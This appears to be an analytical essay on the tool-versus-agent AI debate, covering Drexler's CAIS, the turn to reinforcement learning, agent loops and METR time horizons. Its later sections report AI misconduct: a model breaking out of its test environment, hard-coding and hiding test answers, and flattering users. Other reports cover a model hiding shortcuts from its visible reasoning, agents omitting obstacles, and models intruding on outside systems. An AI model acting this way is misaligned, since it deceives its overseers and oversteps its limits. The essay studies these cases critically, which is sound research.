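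Many of the "actions" Gwern lists are choices within the program, such as which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute, how large a step to take in training, and how to design the network. Karnofsky's instructions permit all of these, since "calculate which action would maximise P" doesn't specify how to do the calculation. A route finder that examines promising roads first already makes such choices. Gwern makes a better point when he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently powerful search might plan how to conduct itself, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computers. This is a reason to doubt that a very capable tool would stay a tool, but not to think that a program becomes dangerous by adjusting its own learning rate.

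### General intelligence without a general agent

Drexler accepted that reinforcement learning is powerful and that people will want systems that act, but he denied that this leads to a single agent with general intelligence. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the basic unit is a service, which uses limited resources and time to do a bounded task for a client. Translation is his standard example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is still to turn one text into another, and having plans about the future of the world would not make it translate better.

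Drexler argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research and development. Eventually, some AI services will develop new ones. If a client asks for something that no existing system can do, some services interpret the request and suggest designs, others build and test the new system, and others monitor it in use. The collection can therefore learn to do anything, even though no single service can do everything, and Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS is in effect the "general" in AGI.

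In this picture, agents are products. A self-driving car acts but does not redesign itself. Its maker can pool the whole fleet's experience, train a new version centrally, test it, and send the same fixed software to every car. Drexler thought this would work better than an agent that rewrites itself, and that a self-improving general agent would therefore offer its owners little they did not already have.

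He also addressed the problem of humans slowing research down by distinguishing three ways they can be involved: participating in each step, guiding the work by setting aims and judging results, and monitoring it for danger. Only participating in each step slows the work. People could guide and monitor very fast research on algorithms from outside, while keeping closer control of applications that affect the world. Human speed would then no longer be the bottleneck described by Amdahl's law. But nobody would approve each step before it happens, so this arrangement gives up the pause that made Karnofsky's tool safe.

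Drexler distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed is an advantage in tactical work such as missile defence and trading, so competition will push people to hand those decisions to AI. In strategy, the quality of the decision matters more, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer people a set of excellent options. People can also take their time choosing a strategy that calls for a fast response. The United States, for example, revises its nuclear strategy over years, though the strategy provides for an immediate strike. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, and thought they could do so without falling behind.

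Drexler's CAIS, like Karnofsky's tool AI, does not equate intelligence with an agent that has its own goals, but its safeguard is different. Karnofsky's tool could consider any problem but carry out nothing, whereas Drexler's services may act as long as each has a narrow job, and only the system as a whole is general. The ideas are related, but there is no sign that one came from the other. Drexler's report cites neither Karnofsky nor Gwern, although Drexler thanks Tallinn, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements, and all three had taken part in the argument of 2011 and 2012. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo saw a clear parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler came to favour precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

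Drexler thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, and he wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that powerful services would come first and help people contain the agents.

### What the boundaries cost

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services might replace people in most difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that work. He added that the division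 has to make sense to people, whereas machine learning systems had repeatedly done better when they found their own ways to divide a task.

Something must also coordinate the services. Ngo pointed out that a service that allocates the others would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and might have to pursue a plan for a very long time. Such a service would be much like the agent that CAIS was meant to make unnecessary. Drexler could reply that the coordinator would itself consist of bounded services, but this answer depends on whether such a coordinator could compete with an agent.

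Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected the modular systems of CAIS to come first on any given task because they need less computing power and data. He thought integrated systems would then gradually replace them, because there is a lot to gain from removing the boundaries between services. Drexler replied that the integrated agent only seems simpler because its machinery is hidden. They disagreed less about the danger, since Shah thought it reasonable to expect that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks.

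Ngo also doubted that people would keep making strategic decisions themselves. He argued that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the firm has no reason to keep the executive and may end up with one system told to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. The history of chess supports Ngo's view where success is easy to measure, as with a share price. Drexler's position is stronger when people disagree about a decision's aim, since better advice does not settle whose preferences should count.

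### One model, many services

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, and critics later complained that it had missed the most important development of the following years. It gave readers the impression that developers would train a separate system for each task. Instead, they trained foundation models, large general-purpose models that they could adapt cheaply to almost any task. In one critic's illustration, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate systems and about $1.01 trillion with a general model. Under those conditions, automation would spread faster, a few companies would supply the models that everyone else builds on, and a flaw in one model could appear across the economy.

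Drexler responded in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems, and that language models were very different from what he had expected. He admitted that they significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build, and that such agents now looked easier to achieve. He still thought the core of CAIS fitted the facts, because developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and instructions. He also knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is more valuable than a well-organised set of models.

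Researchers have since revived the idea with agents as the parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) names CAIS as a precedent for a "patchwork" AGI, in which general intelligence arises from many agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) favours coordinated agents over a single large model. It notes that no one had given a concrete theoretical proof that they are better overall, and tries to provide one. The dispute between Drexler and Shah over integration is still open, but the agents in both papers are far from services that only translate.

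### Prediction and reward

Language models also complicate Gwern's claim that agents learn better. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared them to a forklift, which makes its driver stronger than any weightlifter but has no purposes of its own. A GPT model learns mostly by predicting how a text continues. Barak reasoned that a model that could read a year's physics papers and predict the next one would be extremely intelligent without being an agent. Developers can turn such a model into an agent with instructions or a little extra training, but he estimated that 99.9% of the computation goes into prediction. He thought this was almost unavoidable if a model needs trillions of adjustments, because an agent has to act and wait for a reward before each one.

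When readers pointed Barak to Gwern's essay, he said that people would build agents and that humans need not always be in the loop. He expected specialisation, with many agents drawing on the same passive models, so he thought many competing agents were more likely than a single dominant one. One reader replied that a predictor so easily turned into an agent will not stay a predictor for long. Gwern had noticed something similar in GPT-3, an earlier model that could play the part of an agent though it had been trained only to predict text.

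Developers then changed how they train their models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described a massive shift from larger prediction runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of an existing model in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. SemiAnalysis reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came only from later training. By February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*.

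Barak was right that rewards are an inefficient way to learn. A predictor gets a correction at every word, whereas a system that learns from rewards may write thousands of words before it finds out whether its answer was correct. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* credits most of the recent progress to the extra computation that models do while answering, and notes that reinforcement learning started from a small share of the training budget. But a share of the budget is a poor measure of what the training contributes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of thinking. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers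 now use it in much that way. Models get most of their knowledge from prediction, then learn to act on it through rewards.

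## How have Karnofsky's claims fared?

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described going from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. By then he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell. The longer document behind the post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains what happened to the tool idea.

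In 2012 hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's worries, and Karnofsky assumed that the experts had a good counterargument they were not bothering to state. This is the belief he later gave up most clearly. The tool idea was his best guess at the counterargument. His friends in technical fields found it intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters had given him a good reason to expect agents. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked on machine learning, and gathered that their colleagues mostly had no counterargument and were either uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a case much like the institute's in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher answer it with anything like the tool argument. He concluded that there was no field of experts on the question, and that nobody had clearly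 thought about it more than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

This is weak evidence against tools, since an argument can be sound even if nobody in the field is using it. Karnofsky said the silence made him doubt whether the distinction was important at all, but he also had a better, technical reason. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning produces programs whose workings are extremely hard to follow. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but he considered it more likely to prove infeasible than he once had.

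His later proposals mostly concern how to restrain agents. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a company. The child might limit the adult's authority or knowledge, or have the candidates criticise one another. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), he still thought a world of very capable AIs doing exactly what people wanted would be very scary, much as he had called tools "enormously dangerous" in 2012. He has since joined Anthropic, a leading AI developer whose president is his wife. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists 39 projects he would like to see.

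### Tools first, then agents

The first widely used language models seemed to bear out Karnofsky's forecast, since people asked ChatGPT questions, read the answers and decided what to do about them. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, April 2023) asked who had turned out to be right, and readers disagreed. One thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because single systems were far more general than the tool camp had expected and far less agentic than the agent camp had expected. Another credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

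Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that agents were plainly the default and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would be very wrong if, five years later, nobody had coordinated to hold agents back and the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or to keep learning as they worked.

Neither side had predicted that language models would learn a good deal about what users want by predicting human text, without anybody writing a utility function. Yudkowsky had listed this understanding among the unexplained parts of Karnofsky's program. A researcher at the institute had once illustrated the danger of AI with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. A program that maximises the probability of a full cauldron may keep pouring because extra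 water can raise that probability. One reader in the discussion pointed out that a robot running a model like GPT-4 would very probably fill the cauldron and stop if somebody asked.

AI systems could carry out long series of actions before Kokotajlo's five years were up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models of March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)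 had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Ordinary work is messier than a test, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts that extend the trend to tasks lasting years. It gives little support to the view that tools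 are the default, because the short tasks at OpenAI and Google are also work that people hand over to a machine.

A test built from paid work shows the same trend. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best agent still falls short on most projects.

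Agents have also reached the general public. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, described OpenAI's "Dots", which can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA (2026) in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

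Karnofsky's prediction fits about the first three years of popular language models. It has done badly as a prediction of where AGI was heading because, as Gwern argued, people will pay to have the whole job done.

### The loop that turns text into action

A language model produces only text. To make an agent of one, a developer needs a short program around it:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of commands it may use, and a record of what has happened so far.
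2. The model writes the next command.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The program goes back to the first step, and stops when the model writes that the job is done.

Suppose a shop's website shows the wrong prices. The model writes a command to list the files, and the program runs it and records the list. The model then writes a command to open the file that calculates prices, where the code adds tax twice. Its next two commands delete the extra line and run the shop's tests. The model only writes text, but the website changes because the program runs its commands. Tallinn described this kind of "master" program in 2011.

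Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. Between the second and third steps, a developer can add a line that displays the command and waits for a person to approve it, which makes the system close to his tool. But a developer can remove the line just as easily, and a user who has to approve hundreds of commands has a good reason to want it removed. Karnofsky doubted that anyone would be tempted to hook a car up to Google Maps. The programmer Simon Willison had similarly expected coding agents, which can read and write files and execute commands for their users, to be a niche product. But by June 2025, the three largest AI labs all had one, and he was hearing from people who spent hundreds of dollars a month on them (Willison 2025).

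By late 2021, Gwern had concluded that his rebuttal still basically stood. As evidence of the pressure towards autonomy, he cited military drones, for which he thought promises of human authorisation had lasted less than a decade. But he now put more weight on how hard it had become to distinguish tools from agents. He compared agency to security flaws in software, which are present by default and hard to keep out. He argued that language models learn to produce plans because they learn from text written by people who were pursuing aims. In a later exchange, he recalled that somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release to developers in June 2020.

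His opponent in that exchange was unconvinced, arguing that language models will use whatever tools people give them but show no drive to change the world to their liking, and that they stop once they have responded. Gwern was talking about the ability to act competently, while his opponent was talking about a lasting goal that the model pursues unasked. The opponent had a point against those who thought that so much general ability would have to come with such a goal. But the loop keeps giving the model a goal for as long as the job lasts, so a model without that drive can still be a useful or dangerous agent.

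MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, made a stronger claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement argues that developers cannot get a docile tool merely by wishing for one, because they grow AI systems through training rather than craft them, and that the systems become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. The supplement adds that companies are building agents on purpose, because users want them and investors are excited about them.

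The commercial explanation is well supported and accounts for most of what has happened since 2023. The other explanation is harder to establish, because both examples come from models that people had already given tasks and commands to run. They show that an agent may pick a method its makers never wanted, but not that a model which only answers questions would start to act. Training still blurs Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Some writers on AI safety had preferred agents whose agency came entirely from the surrounding program, because people could read each step. Once a developer rewards a model for finishing jobs inside that program, some of the agency is in the model and stays there even if the developer removes the program.

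Events in 2026 give some support to Karnofsky's more basic claim that tools are safer. Anthropic (2026) reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A model that could only show its output to a person could not have done that without the person's help.

### Reports that mislead without a plot

A failure at OpenAI in April 2025 is a good test of Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive, because it involved a chatbot giving ordinary advice. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down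 ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released it.

Yudkowsky warned in 2012 against rewarding an adviser for the user's happiness, and Drexler worried that the most popular advice would be the most seductive. Both came close to describing what happened with GPT-4o. People rewarded answers that pleased them, and training produced more of those answers, which didn't require GPT-4o to have a plan.

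*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training error that bears on the second line of Karnofsky's instructions, in which the tool summarises its calculation for the user. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its account, and Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

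Smaller omissions also occur without such an accident. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) found that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the problem. According to MIRI's supplement, users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported that the model hid its hard-coded answers by putting the functions that contained them in different files.

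All this weakens Karnofsky's inference more than his premise. He may have been right that a program without goals has no motive to deceive. But his route finder draws its map by a rule that a programmer wrote, so the map follows from the calculation. A language model's explanation of its answer is itself trained output, and it can diverge from the calculation behind the answer whenever training rewards how the explanation looks. When that happens, a person who reads the explanation before acting isn't checking how the model reached its answer.

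### Help with safety research

In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky returned to his old hope that AI could help people make agents safe, which he described as getting AIs to do "our alignment homework". Huge numbers of human-level systems might do the equivalent of thousands of years of research in a few months. The plan depends on the systems being unable or unwilling to cheat their supervisors. Karnofsky disliked it and called it lazy, but he thought it could work.

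By August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had used AI systems as alignment researchers at Anthropic (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The systems reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is much the kind of help Karnofsky hoped for, but he had pictured people consulting a tool before they let any agent run, whereas Anthropic used agents to work out how to make other models safer. The automated researchers could tell when a method was working because people already knew how to measure these failures.

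Without such a measure, the results have been poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, or about nine fewer pairs than the best model. In a rerun that November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

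METR's staff found a similar weakness when they asked models to design new tests of AI systems. They considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier.

The task in *TASTE* is almost exactly the job of Karnofsky's tool AI, which is to compare options and tell a person which is best. Models did worse at this than at carrying out experiments, a job he would have given to an agent. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, because it works best where a computer can score the result, and no computer can yet score a research proposal.

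### Answers that come with a proof

In mathematics, people can now trust some answers without trusting whatever produced them. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A person still has to understand the theorem's statement and definitions and trust the checker's small core, but doesn't have to follow the proof or the search that found it.

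In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, along with a version for Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked on the problem for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. Anthropic has reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, turning an argument that few mathematicians can follow in full into one that a computer can check.

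In a limited field, these cases answer Yudkowsky's objection about advice that nobody can check. People can rely on a checked proof without trusting its author, even if the proof is as intricate as the cancer-curing protein in his example. The check works equally well whether the author is a tool, an agent or a hostile machine, so Karnofsky's distinction no longer decides whether people can rely on answers to questions of this kind. The distinction still matters for what the system does while it is searching, which the check does not cover.

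Few practical questions can be stated mathematically with enough precision to check a proof about them. Karnofsky had said of cryptography that the definitions can be wrong as well as the proofs. A proof checker such as Lean catches only errors in the proofs. A machine-checked proof that an agent's goals are Friendly would first need a definition of what humans want, and Lean would accept the proof even if that definition left something out.
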